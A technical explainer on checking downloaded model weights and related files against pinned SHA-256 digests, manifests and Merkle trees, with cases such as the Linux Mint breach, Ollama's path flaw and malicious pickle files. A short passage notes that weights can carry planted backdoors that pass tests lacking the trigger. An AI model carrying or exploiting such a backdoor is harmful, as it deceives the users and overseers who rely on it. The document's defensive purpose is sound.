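# Verifying model weights and software dependencies from untrusted servers with pinned digests

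## What a download check must establish, and against whom

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the large arrays of numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Most people download the weights as ordinary files from third-party servers. A pinned digest is a short fingerprint of the correct file that the user's software holds before the download begins. The software computes the same kind of fingerprint from the bytes it receives and rejects them if the two differ, so the user doesn't have to trust the server. Package managers have long done this for ordinary software. Weights are harder to check because the files are far larger and nobody can read one and see what it will do.

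### From the publisher to a local disk

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave their size as 1.56 TB. Hugging Face lists a copy under another user's account that consists of 118 files. Of these, 96 are numbered weight files, most of them close to 17 GB, and the rest are small files, including a licence, configuration files and several Python programs. Such copies are normal, but a user who finds one cannot tell from the names and sizes whether it matches what Moonshot AI uploaded.

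Moonshot AI is the publisher here, the organisation that produces the files and specifies which bytes are correct. Hugging Face runs the hub, the service where publishers keep their model repositories. According to *Xet*, Hugging Face's documentation of its storage system, a repository holds small pointer files in place of large files, whose data is kept in separate remote storage. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes how the client (the user's download software) first requests instructions for reconstructing the file from a storage service, then downloads the pieces and joins them.

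The pieces may come through a content delivery network (CDN), a group of caching servers that keep copies near users. A July 2026 forum answer in *Download via Xet* reproduces Hugging Face's list of the nine hostnames that a company with a strict firewall has to allow, which cover the hub, the storage service and the CDNs. Hugging Face had revised the list only days before. The client then writes the files into a local cache. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the familiar file name in the cache is a link to a stored blob named after the file's hash.

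A distribution server is any machine that delivers the bytes, whether it belongs to the hub, a CDN or a university mirror. A download check is meant to work even if any of these servers is hostile. Users can't practically vet each one when they don't know which CDN machine will respond or whether the list of hosts will be the same next month.

### Digests, pins, manifests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. For example, HyperAccel's hub page *tiny-random-kimi-k2 / model.safetensors* displays a SHA-256 digest beginning with ddd7923b for the 682 MB weight file of a small test model. Anyone who has the file can recompute the digest. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest.

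A pin is an expected digest that the client holds before it contacts the server. A user who instead copies the digest from the hub's page during the download can confirm only that the transfer did not corrupt the file, because whoever controls the hub can change both the file and the displayed digest.

A manifest lists the files in a release, with the digest and usually the size of each. Kimi K3 would need one with 118 entries. The manifest is also a file with its own digest, so a client can verify the whole 1.56 TB release by pinning that one digest.

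To sign a file digitally, the publisher uses a private key to compute a value, the signature, from the file or its digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Unlike a pinned digest, a public key can also be used to check files created after the client obtained the key. But anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

Both methods need a root of trust, which is the digest or public key that the client accepts without further proof and on which every other check depends.

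### The two hash properties

Far more files than digests are possible, so some different files must share a digest. The check depends on nobody being able to find them. H denotes the hash function and n the digest length in bits.

Second-preimage resistance means that, given a file x, nobody can find a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x). An attacker facing a sound hash function can do no better than try one file after another. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ for an n-bit digest, so an attack on SHA-256 is expected to take around 2²⁵⁶ tries. This property stops anyone who tries to replace the file after an honest publisher has settled on it, because they have to match a digest they did not choose. That includes an eavesdropper on the network, the mirror, an intruder at the hub, and a person with access to the user's disk.

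Collision resistance means that nobody can find two different files with the same digest. This is a stronger requirement because the attacker may now choose both files. Among k files there are about k²/2 pairs, so for an n-bit digest a match becomes likely once k approaches 2^(n/2). For SHA-256 that is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ files, and a machine computing a billion billion digests per second would need roughly ten trillion years to hash them.

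The attacker here is whoever prepares the file before anyone pins it, such as a dishonest publisher or a contributor who gives a file to an honest publisher. Suppose a publisher could make a harmless and a harmful model with the same digest. It could show the harmless one to an auditor, let the auditor publish the digest, and later send the harmful one to selected clients, whose checks would pass. Weight files would suit this attack well because an attacker can usually change a few of their billions of numbers slightly without visibly affecting the model.

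Researchers have published colliding files for both MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either. A SHA-1 pin on an honest publisher's file therefore still stops a hostile mirror from swapping the file, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who prepared two colliding files in order to swap them later. As far as anyone knows, SHA-256 resists both collision and second-preimage attacks.

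### The attackers

The first attacker is someone on the network between client and server, such as the operator of a public wireless network. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, protects against this attacker fairly well. The server uses a certificate to prove that it controls its hostname, and then the client and server encrypt their traffic and detect any changes made to it in transit.

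TLS authenticates the server, not the file. If a CDN machine has the wrong bytes on its disk, TLS will deliver them to the client unaltered. A Kimi K3 download involves TLS connections to several hosts, and each connection authenticates a hostname under huggingface.co or hf.co, not Moonshot AI. Some companies also run proxies that decrypt their employees' traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again under their own certificate, so the protected connection ends at the proxy. The forum answer in *Download via Xet* mentions such inspection as a possible cause of failed downloads. *Security*, in the documentation for The Update Framework, a widely known design for software updates, adds that a client relying on SSL (the older name for TLS) alone depends on a single online key, and that an attacker who obtains the key can compromise the client.

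A hostile mirror has more freedom because it is the server. The Update Framework lists several attacks it can attempt. It can send arbitrary files, old versions with known flaws, or a genuine file other than the one the client requested. It can also combine files that were never part of the same release, or send endless data until the disk is full. For a release that the client has pinned, a manifest with names, digests and sizes defeats all of these attacks. The mirror can still refuse to deliver files or hide a newer release.

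A compromised hub is worse than a hostile mirror because the hub also displays the digests, resolves version names and reports malware scan results. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported a hub intrusion in July, with no evidence of tampering with public models. A client can still rely on a pin that it recorded before such an intrusion or obtained by a route that does not pass through the hub, but not on a digest read from the hub's page during the intrusion.

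Someone may also alter the file after it has arrived, for example another user of a shared computing cluster who can write to the cache. The cached blob keeps its hash as its name even if its contents change, so a client that checks only the name will not detect the change. The client has to recompute the digest before it loads the file. If the attacker can also edit the pin or the checking program, no check on that machine helps.

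The last attacker is a compromised publisher. If an intruder changes the weights before the publisher computes the digest, every client will verify the intruder's version, because a pin protects only against changes made after it was created. A pin also doesn't protect a user who takes it from an impostor's model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) includes in its threat model an attacker who uploads a malicious model to a trusted platform disguised as a legitimate one. If a user pins that model, the malicious file will pass the digest check. The paper cites earlier monitoring of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models in three months.

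### What wrong bytes can do

The worst case depends on the file format. Python's built-in pickle module saves an object as a sequence of instructions, which a small interpreter runs to load the object. Most of the instructions rebuild data, but some import functions by name and others call them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack in which one instruction fetches the function that runs shell commands and another calls it with a command the attacker has written into the file. The command runs during loading, before anyone queries the model. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

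Some popular repositories still distribute models in pickle format. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories owned by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025, but this probably overstates the exposure. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.70 billion monthly downloads to repositories that hold both a pickle version and one in the newer safetensors format, since publishers often keep the old file for legacy purposes. A client that downloads from such a repository may never open the pickle.

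A safetensors file contains tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and a header that describes them. It contains no instructions to run. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside security audit of the format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution.

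The safetensors format protects the computer that loads a model, but it doesn't prevent tampering with the model's behaviour. In announcing a library for signing models, Google describes weights as uninspectable and points out that an attacker could alter them slightly or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. A backdoored safetensors file is still valid, so it loads without errors, and the model may do well on every test that omits the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

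A safe weight format does not make the whole download safe either. Digregorio and colleagues observe that users of weights-only files must instead trust the code that defines the model's architecture, which they also have to obtain. For example, the loading example for Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's page sets trust_remote_code, which lets the loading library run Python files from the repository. An attacker who replaced one of those files, which is under 7 kB, would gain about as much as from a malicious pickle, and a client that had pinned only the 96 weight files would not detect the change.

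Formats that describe a complete model as plain data have failed too. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two libraries that advertise secure loading. In one, a JSON configuration file could name Python's function for starting other programs as a layer of the network, and Keras would call that function while loading the model. Keras has since restricted what such a file may import. Pinning works the same way for every format, so it is sensible to pin every file in the release, however harmless it looks.

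### Integrity, authenticity, freshness and safety

People who ask whether a download is "verified" may have any of four things in mind.

Integrity means that the downloaded bytes are the ones the client meant to pin, whether or not that was a wise choice. It is the only one of the four properties that a pin establishes.

Authenticity means that a particular publisher intended these bytes. When a client copies a pin from the publisher's own website or a printed paper, the authenticity comes from that route, and the pin is only as trustworthy as the route. A signature ties a file more directly to the holder of a key, but the client still has to learn from somewhere that the key is Moonshot AI's.

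Freshness means that the bytes are current. In a rollback attack, a server presents an old, correctly signed version as if it were the latest. In a freeze attack, it hides the existence of a newer version. A pin prevents rollback in a narrow sense, because the client accepts only the pinned version. If anything, it makes a freeze attack easier, because a client pinned to a flawed July release will keep accepting that release and rejecting the corrected one until somebody changes the pin. The Update Framework is designed so that trust expires unless someone renews it, whereas a bare digest has no expiry date. The lack of an expiry date is an advantage for a researcher who wants to repeat last year's experiment on exactly the same weights.

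Safety means that the bytes are harmless, which neither a signature nor a digest can show. A publisher can sign a harmful model as easily as a harmless one, and a harmful file can match its pinned digest. Claims about verification tend to overstate what it can do. Google writes that, provided the training infrastructure is sound, signing a model and checking the signature at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", which is true only of the model's origin. Establishing safety requires examining the contents, and the tools for that are still crude. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to scan pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models when Qin and colleagues tested it. Digregorio and colleagues showed that exploits of the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops could pass Hugging Face's scanners undetected.

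## Checking a download against a pinned manifest

A client that has pinned the SHA-256 digest of a release's manifest can fetch everything else, including the manifest, from a server it doesn't trust.

### The procedure

Besides D, the client needs a limit on the size of the manifest, since it has no list in which to look that size up. It then works through these steps:

1. Download the manifest, and stop if it exceeds the limit.
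2. Compute the digest of the bytes received. If it differs from D, delete them and stop.
3. Parse those same bytes into entries, each with a path, a size and a digest. Reject the whole manifest if it has no entries, if two entries share a path, if a path leads outside the download folder, or if a digest is anything other than 64 hexadecimal characters.
4. Create an empty temporary folder that other users can't write to. Request each listed file, write it there, and compute its digest as the bytes arrive. Stop if the server sends more bytes than the entry allows.
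5. Compare the file's size and digest with its entry. If either differs, delete the file, then stop or try another server.
6. When every file has passed, move the folder to the place from which the model will load.

Hashing the manifest before parsing it matters because parsers have bugs, and the client would otherwise run its parser on whatever the attacker sent. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, use the same construction. In the Open Container Initiative (OCI) format, a reference to a file consists of its type, digest and size. The specification advises clients to check the size before the digest, and to avoid heavy processing until both checks are done. The Update Framework likewise withholds a file from the application until the checks are complete.

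Hashing during the download keeps memory use low. The Rust library polyvoice, for example, streams models in chunks of 64 KiB. *modelintegrity* (2026), a Go package that checks model files on disk before a server loads them, also streams each file. The package reports a missing file, a wrong size and changed bytes as separate failures, so an operator can tell an interrupted download from a file that somebody altered.

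### A worked example

Suppose a publisher releases a small model as four files. The tokenizer file defines how the software splits text into the units the model processes, and the chat template defines how it arranges a conversation into a single input. The digests below are invented and shortened to their first eight characters.

| Path | Size in bytes | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 682,000,000 | 91b4e07c… |
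| config.json | 1,214 | 3fa8120d… |
| tokenizer.json | 9,085,000 | c67d55e1… |
| chat_template.jinja | 3,877 | 08e2b9f6… |

The manifest is a text file of a few hundred bytes with these four entries. The client holds the manifest's digest D and requests the release from a hostile mirror.

If the mirror changes one byte of the weights, the file still has 682,000,000 bytes but its digest no longer begins with 91b4e07c, so step 5 rejects it. The mirror could edit the manifest to list the new digest, but the edited manifest would no longer hash to D.

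The mirror may instead withhold the chat template. The client then finds a manifest entry with no matching file and stops before step 6. The mirror can't get around this by removing the entry from the manifest, for the same reason as before. A client that continued without the template might fall back to a default one and format conversations in a way the model's publisher didn't intend. This is a risk wherever a manifest can mark files as optional. The loader in Memvid, another Rust library, only issues a warning when an optional file is missing, so the server controls whether the client gets that file.

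An extra file on the server, such as a Python program, has no effect because the client requests only the files the manifest lists. It would matter to a client that copied the server's whole directory or unpacked an archive before checking it. Files left over from an earlier download can cause the same problem, so step 4 starts with an empty folder. *modelintegrity* checks only the files listed in the manifest, so it wouldn't detect an extra one.

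The mirror can also swap two genuine files, sending the tokenizer file when the client requests config.json. The check still fails because each manifest entry ties a digest to a path. A client that checked only whether the file's digest appeared somewhere in the manifest would accept the swap.

Finally, the mirror can send data without end. The client therefore stops one byte past a file's listed size, which for the chat template is byte 3,878. The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* describes how YUM, then a common Linux package manager, kept writing an endless index file until the disk was full, then exited without an error message and left the file behind. A full disk on Fedora or Ubuntu could stop logging, corrupt databases and halt mail delivery. Another package manager, APT, would accept up to 4 GB per file on 32-bit machines, even though its signed index listed the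 packages' sizes. The client also needs a time limit, because a server can send the right number of bytes extremely slowly.

### The probability of a forgery

Suppose an honest publisher made the release, but the client accepts a file that differs from the publisher's. If the accepted manifest also differs from the publisher's, the server has found a second file with digest D. Otherwise, the server has found a second file with the digest listed in one of the manifest's entries. Either would break second-preimage resistance, so forging any part of the release is as hard as breaking the hash function.

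If we model the hash function as assigning a random n-bit digest to every new file, each candidate matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that at least one of q candidates matches is then 1 − (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^q, which is at most q/2ⁿ and very close to q/2ⁿ when q is much smaller than 2ⁿ.

For SHA-256, n is 256, and 2²⁵⁶ is about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. A machine that computed a billion billion digests per second for ten years would try about 3 × 10²⁶ candidates and have about a 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ chance of success.

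A longer manifest gives the server more digests to match, but the effect is small. Kimi K3's release would have 119 digests, one for each of its 118 files and one for the manifest. Even if every candidate could match any of them, the bound would rise only to 119q/2²⁵⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁹ for the same machine. Large weight files add little extra protection. SHA-256 processes a file in order, in 64-byte blocks, so an attacker can hash the first 17 GB once and then vary only the end.

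SHA-256 is slightly weaker than a random function for very long files. According to *Hash Functions*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, its second-preimage strength is 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 64-byte blocks in the file. That leaves 222 bits for a 1 TiB file, which has 2³⁴ blocks, and about 228 bits for one of Kimi K3's 17 GB weight files. An attack requiring 2²²² steps is still far beyond any conceivable computer, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

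Truncating the digest makes a forgery sixteen times easier for each hexadecimal character that the client leaves out of the comparison, because each character carries four bits.

| Characters compared | Bits | Expected tries | Time at a billion tries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4 seconds |
| 16 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 580 years |
| 32 | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |
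| 64 | 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

People often quote only the first eight characters of a digest, such as ddd7923b for HyperAccel's test model. That is enough to recognise a file in conversation, but an attacker with one machine could produce a matching file in seconds. Matching sixteen characters would take a thousand such machines about seven months. A hostile mirror has no realistic chance of matching 32 characters, but a dishonest publisher could make two files with the same 32 characters in about 2⁶⁴ tries. Truncation saves only a few bytes per file, so clients have no good reason to do it.

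### What a hostile server can still do

The server can refuse to deliver anything. An attacker who can intercept and modify a client's traffic can always deny service, so The Update Framework requires only that the client detect that it couldn't update. A client with a pin has a fairly good remedy, since it can download the same bytes from any other server that has them.

A rejected download does more harm if it leads the user to abandon the check. When a digest doesn't match, the model download tool mold deletes the file and displays an error that suggests trying again, or using `--skip-verify` "if the file was intentionally updated on HuggingFace". The user can't tell whether the update was intentional, and a hostile server can trigger the same error at any time. Waiting for mold's maintainers to publish a new pin would be safer.

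A download also reveals to the server what the client requested, when, and from which network address. A company's interest in a particular model may be commercially sensitive. Pinning doesn't hide this information, and The Update Framework explicitly excludes doing so from its goals. Encryption hides the request from people on the network but not from the server. An organisation can keep an internal mirror to hide from outside servers which employee wants which model, though those servers still receive the mirror's requests.

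### Where the expected digest comes from

The probability calculation assumes that D is correct. If the server can influence D, it doesn't need to attack SHA-256, because it can send its own manifest along with that manifest's digest. A checksum from the same server as the file therefore detects only accidental corruption.

In 2016, for example, attackers breached the website of the Linux distribution Linux Mint and changed its download links to point to a version with a backdoor, according to *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software supply-chain attacks. Hundreds of users downloaded it on 20 February. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that the intruder also changed the checksum on the website, so the malicious image passed when users checked it.

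Linux Mint used MD5 checksums, but SHA-256 would have made no difference against an intruder who controls the website, as Lee points out in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*. Lee overstates the weakness of MD5 in writing that it would not be difficult to make a backdoored image with the same checksum as the legitimate one, since the practical attacks produce collisions, not second preimages. The attackers needed neither a collision nor a second preimage. According to the CNCF entry, they did not compromise the developers' keys, so a signature would have exposed the false image to any user who already had the right public key.

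The same distinction is easy to overlook in software that checks digests automatically. CRI-O, the program that runs containers in Red Hat's OpenShift platform, always checks the parts of an image against its manifest. But according to Red Hat, it checks the manifest itself only when it knows the manifest's digest, either because the user specified it or because CRI-O is also validating a signature. Otherwise the registry, the server that stores the images, supplies both the parts and the list of their digests, so a hostile registry can change the parts, update the list to match, and still pass the checks.

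A client can obtain D independently of the distribution server in several ways.

Pinned digests can be compiled into the client. Kintsugi, a program that uses a small local language model to write summaries and risk scores, stores each model's address and SHA-256 digest as constants in its source code. An attacker who could change these constants could also change the rest of the program, so the user doesn't have to trust anyone new. The Update Framework distributes its initial keys the same way, assuming that a good copy arrived with the updater. However, every new model requires a new version of the program. Kintsugi's developers expect models to change quickly, so they also let users choose their own local model file, which isn't subject to the built-in pin.

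**Committed to a repository.** A team can store its pins alongside its source code, where the history shows who changed each one and when. This makes updates easier, but a reviewer can't tell whether a new digest is correct by looking at its 64 characters, so much depends on how the person or program proposing it obtained it. *check and update*, a script that looks up new checksums for model files, checks whether Hugging Face's scan has flagged the model's repository as unsafe, then gets the new SHA-256 digest from Hugging Face too. If an intruder had already replaced the file and its displayed digest on Hugging Face, the team would pin the intruder's version.

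The publisher can provide the digest over a second channel, such as a paper, its own website or a telephone call. An attacker then has to control this channel as well as the distribution server. How much harder that is depends on how separate the two are. A website doesn't add much security if the same stolen password gives access to both it and the publisher's hub account.

The channel that delivers the digest also needs protection. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), a draft web standard, lets a web page include the expected digest of a script that the browser fetches from another server. According to the draft, if the page travels over an unprotected connection, an attacker on the network can alter or remove the digest. The check then protects only against a compromise of the server that holds the script.

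For a single widely used model, a compiled-in pin is probably the hardest of these to subvert. Most teams use many models and change them often, so they will need repository pins. They should get each new digest from the publisher through a channel other than the hub.

### Missing digests

When a client can't complete a check, the check fails closed if the client rejects the file and fails open if the client accepts it. Which one happens often depends on how the program treats an empty field.

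Before Kintsugi downloads or loads a pinned model, it checks that the digest has 64 characters and stops with an error if it doesn't. In the published code, the digests of both default models are still empty, so the downloader refuses to fetch either. The developers also wrote a test to confirm this refusal.

Koe's *fix(model): skip sha256 check for non-LFS files in manifest* proposes the opposite behaviour. Koe is another program that downloads models. Its command for generating manifests left the digest empty for small files such as config.json, which the hub doesn't keep in its large-file storage (LFS). The downloader compared each file's real digest with the empty field and always found a mismatch, so nobody could download a release that contained such a file. Under the proposed change, the downloader skips the digest check when the field is empty and compares the file size instead.

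This solves the usability problem but leaves the small files open to substitution. JSON allows extra spaces between its elements, so an attacker can write a shorter malicious configuration and pad it to the right size. Digregorio and colleagues showed that configuration files can be dangerous by using one to make Keras run a program. It would be better for the manifest generator to download the small files from a trusted copy and hash them, which takes a fraction of a second.

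Other tools have similar gaps. PumaGuard's downloader verifies a checksum only if the calling code provides one. The manifest format of hubdl, which downloads from model hubs, allows a dash in place of the digest. *download_model.sh*, which fetches a model for the Opus audio software, stops if the checksum is wrong but skips the check if the computer lacks the sha256sum program. An optional check may suit a tool that checks only for damaged downloads, but it is dangerous when users believe it protects them against a hostile server.

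Some checks are designed to fail open. Under W3C's draft, a browser that recognises none of the hash functions named in the page accepts the script without checking it. This is meant to let websites adopt stronger functions without breaking in older browsers, but it also means that a typo such as "sha265" silently turns the check off. The draft therefore adds a setting, Integrity-Policy, that lets a website tell browsers to block external scripts that lack a usable digest.

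A strict checking library can still fail open if the calling program misuses it. *modelintegrity* rejects malformed digests, but its function for checking a whole manifest returns an error only for problems such as a malformed entry. It records files that fail the check in a separate report, so a program that checks only for an error will load altered files. The report also counts as successful when every listed file passes, which is always true of an empty manifest, so step 3 forbids manifests with no entries.

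### Unsafe paths

The client writes files to the paths listed in the manifest, so a malicious manifest can make it write to the wrong place. For example, the path ../../settings goes two folders up, outside the download folder.

The security company Wiz found this flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Wiz's *Probllama* explains that Ollama named each stored file after the digest in the manifest but didn't check that the digest had the right format. Wiz set up a private registry whose manifest had a file path in the digest field, and Ollama wrote the file to that path. In installations using Docker, a common container system, Ollama's server ran with full administrator rights, which let the researchers overwrite a system file that lists code for Linux to load whenever a program starts. They then asked Ollama for a chat response, which started a new process and ran their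 code.

Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours after receiving the report in May 2024 and released it three days later. According to OSV's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2024-37032* (2024), the program didn't require digests to have 64 hexadecimal digits. OCI's specification requires them for SHA-256 and forbids capital letters. The documentation for a widely used digest library, reproduced in EVE-OS's *go digest*, tells programmers to always validate digests from untrusted input.

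A pinned D would have stopped Wiz's registry from substituting this manifest for a legitimate one. The client should validate the paths anyway, because a malicious publisher can put a bad path in a manifest before anyone pins it. It should reject absolute paths and any path that contains "..", and it should not follow links that lead out of the folder. On systems that ignore capitalisation, it also has to reject file names that differ only in capitalisation, because the second file would overwrite the first.

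### Ambiguous manifests

A digest fixes the bytes of a manifest, but two programs may still interpret those bytes differently. containerd's *Ambiguous OCI manifest parsing* describes a case in a widely used container program. OCI has one type of document that lists the parts of an image and another that lists several manifests. Older versions of the specification allowed a document to be valid as both. The program used the Content-Type header to decide which type it had received, but the server sends that header alongside the document, and the digest doesn't cover it.

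A hostile registry could therefore send the same document twice with different labels, and the client would install different content each time even though the digest was correct both times. Chainguard carries a related advisory for registry software, which attributes the problem to an oversight that removed the type field from the manifest. In response, containerd's developers changed it to reject any document that mixes the fields of the two types.

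Model manifests can have the same weakness. If a JSON manifest lists config.json twice with different digests, some parsers keep the first entry and others keep the last. An auditor and a client could then approve different files under the same D. The Update Framework requires a format that clients can interpret without ambiguity. For a model manifest, the hashed bytes should therefore include everything that affects its interpretation, and the client should reject duplicates and unknown types instead of guessing.

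### Changes between the check and the load

Even if a client recomputes the digest just before loading the file, the file can change between the check and the load. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Kintsugi has such a gap despite its careful treatment of empty pins. Its downloader reads the whole response into memory without a byte limit, writes it to disk under the final file name, and only then checks it. Another program that opens the model before the check finishes gets an unchecked file. Kintsugi deletes the file if the check fails. A crash before then leaves the file on disk, although Kintsugi will check it again before the next use. After a successful check, the function returns the file's path and the loading code has to reopen the file, so somebody with write access to the folder could replace it in between.

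For small files, the client can close the gap by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and parsing that same copy. This is often impractical for weights. Many loaders map a weight file into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk only when the program needs it, possibly long after the check. The client can keep the files in a folder that only its own account can write to, which stops other users of the machine from changing them but doesn't stop malicious software running under the same account. Tree hashing lets the client check each part as the program reads it.

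Container software has the same limitation. Red Hat notes that CRI-O doesn't recheck an image's unpacked files on disk, so someone who gains access to the machine can alter them after a correct download.

The gap can also arise when a program downloads a file twice. A script might verify every file in a release and then give the loading library the repository's name instead of the path to the checked folder. The library may contact the hub and load whatever the name refers to at that moment. To prevent this, the script should pass the local path and turn off network access during loading.

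## Hashing very large weight files

A client has to read every byte of a file to compute its digest, so larger files take longer to check. Because SHA-256 processes a file in order, extra processor cores don't speed up the hashing of a single file.

### The cost of repeated checks

The time to hash a file is its size divided by the hashing speed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor (CPU) would need 50 to 100 hours to compute SHA-256 digests for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At 1.5 GB per second, hashing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take about 17 minutes. Some hash functions are much slower. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that GPT2-XL, an older 8.6 GB language model, takes up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the function.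 At that speed, about 0.33 GB per second, Kimi K3 would take about 79 minutes.

If the client hashes the bytes as they arrive, the first check adds almost nothing to the download time, which for Kimi K3 is about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second (0.125 GB per second).

Files can change on disk after the first check, so a careful client hashes them again before each load. These later checks add the most time. If a company started extra servers to meet a rise in demand, each one would spend 17 minutes hashing before it could answer a query. Gan and Ghodsi argue that such delays can force users to choose between efficiency and security. They want a check before every use because insiders can alter stored models too, and they cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance. According to Spoczynski and Melara, slow checks lead operators to cache the results, so the software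 records that a model has passed and skips the next check. An attacker can then change the weights after the check or tamper with the record.

Operators can avoid part of the delay without new cryptography. Kimi K3's weights come in 96 files, each with its own digest in the manifest, so different cores can hash different files at the same time. Eight cores would cut the 17 minutes to just over two if the disks can deliver 12 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi describe conventional signing as hashing the whole model as one stream of bytes, which overstates the delay for a release split into many files.

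### Building a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, does within a single file what the manifest does for a release. For a file of four chunks, the publisher builds it as follows, where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other:

1. Cut the file into chunks c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄.
2. Hash each chunk to get the leaf hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
3. Hash each neighbouring pair of leaf hashes, which gives h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
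4. Hash those two results together. The final digest, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), is the root.

A larger file needs more rounds of pairing. If a round has an odd number of digests, the publisher can add a padding value.

The client pins the root. To check c₃ on its own, it needs only h₄ and h₁₂, which form the proof for that chunk. It hashes c₃, hashes the result with h₄, hashes h₁₂ with that result, and compares the final value with the pin. The proof can come from the same hostile server as the chunk. A false chunk can pass only if the server has found a different input with the same digest at some step, which would break second-preimage resistance.

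The hash function must treat chunks and pairs of digests differently, for example by adding a different prefix to each. Otherwise a server could present the 64 bytes h₁ ‖ h₂ as a chunk of a much shorter file, and the check would pass. Pinning the file's size along with the root also prevents this.

Splitting a 1 TiB file (2⁴⁰ bytes) into 64 KiB chunks (2¹⁶ bytes) gives a tree with 2²⁴ leaves, or 16,777,216. Each round of hashing halves the number of digests, so reaching the root takes 24 rounds and a proof contains 24 digests. At 32 bytes per digest, the proof is 768 bytes, or 1.2% of the chunk size. The leaf hashes total 2²⁴ × 32 bytes, or 512 MiB, which is 0.05% of the file size.

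The tree contains about 2²⁵ digests that an attacker could try to match, so a forgery would take at least 2²³¹ tries instead of 2²⁵⁶, which is still infeasible.

The server can attach a proof to each chunk, which lets the client start checking immediately but adds 12 GiB to the whole download. Alternatively, the client can download all the leaf hashes first, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the pin. It can then check each chunk by computing a single hash. Larger chunks make the list of leaf hashes shorter, but the client has to receive more data before it can reject a bad chunk.

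| Chunk size | Leaves in a 1 TiB file | Proof per chunk | All leaf hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 KiB | 16,777,216 | 768 bytes | 512 MiB |
| 1 MiB | 1,048,576 | 640 bytes | 32 MiB |
| 16 MiB | 65,536 | 512 bytes | 2 MiB |

Suppose a hostile mirror alters the thousandth chunk of this file. A client that has pinned only the digest of the whole file must download the full 1 TiB, which takes about two and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, before it can detect the change. The failed check doesn't show which chunk is bad, so the client has to download everything again. A client with the root rejects the bad chunk as soon as its 64 KiB have arrived and requests that chunk from another server. It can also download from many untrusted servers at once and identify which ones sent bad data.

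After the download, the tree also lets the client check each chunk as the program reads it, instead of hashing the whole file first. Different cores can hash different chunks of the same file. BLAKE3, a newer hash function with a 256-bit digest, splits its input into 1 KiB pieces and combines their hashes in a built-in tree, so many cores can work on one digest.

### Xet's chunks and file hashes

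Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, identifies files by tree hashes. Its main purpose is to avoid storing the same data twice when a publisher uploads a slightly changed model. Xet splits files into chunks and chooses the boundaries according to the content. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 2)* (2026) explains that an insertion then usually affects only the chunks near it. With fixed-size chunks, inserting one byte near the start of a file would shift everything after it and change every later chunk.

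Frank Denis's June 2026 draft specification of Hugging Face's protocol gives the exact rule for dividing a file into chunks. The client keeps a 64-bit number as it reads the file, and for each byte it shifts the number left by one bit and adds a value from a fixed table. It ends the chunk when the top 16 bits are all zero, which happens by chance about once in 65,536 bytes. Chunks must be between 8 KiB and 128 KiB, though the last one in a file can be smaller. Each byte's contribution is gone after 64 shifts, so a boundary set by the zero bits depends only on the 64 bytes before it. The old and new boundaries therefore soon coincide again after an insertion.

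The client hashes each chunk with BLAKE3 in keyed mode, in which a 32-byte key changes the output. It uses one key for chunks and another for the inner nodes of the tree, so nobody can present a list of hashes as a chunk. The keys are public and printed in the draft. Each inner node combines two to nine children, and its input lists every child's hash and size. A final keyed hash of the root gives the file hash.

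To download a file, the client sends the file's hash to the server. The server replies with a list of xorbs (containers holding up to 64 MiB of chunk data before compression) and the chunks to take from each. According to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), after decompressing and joining these chunks, the client can recompute the file hash to check the file's integrity.

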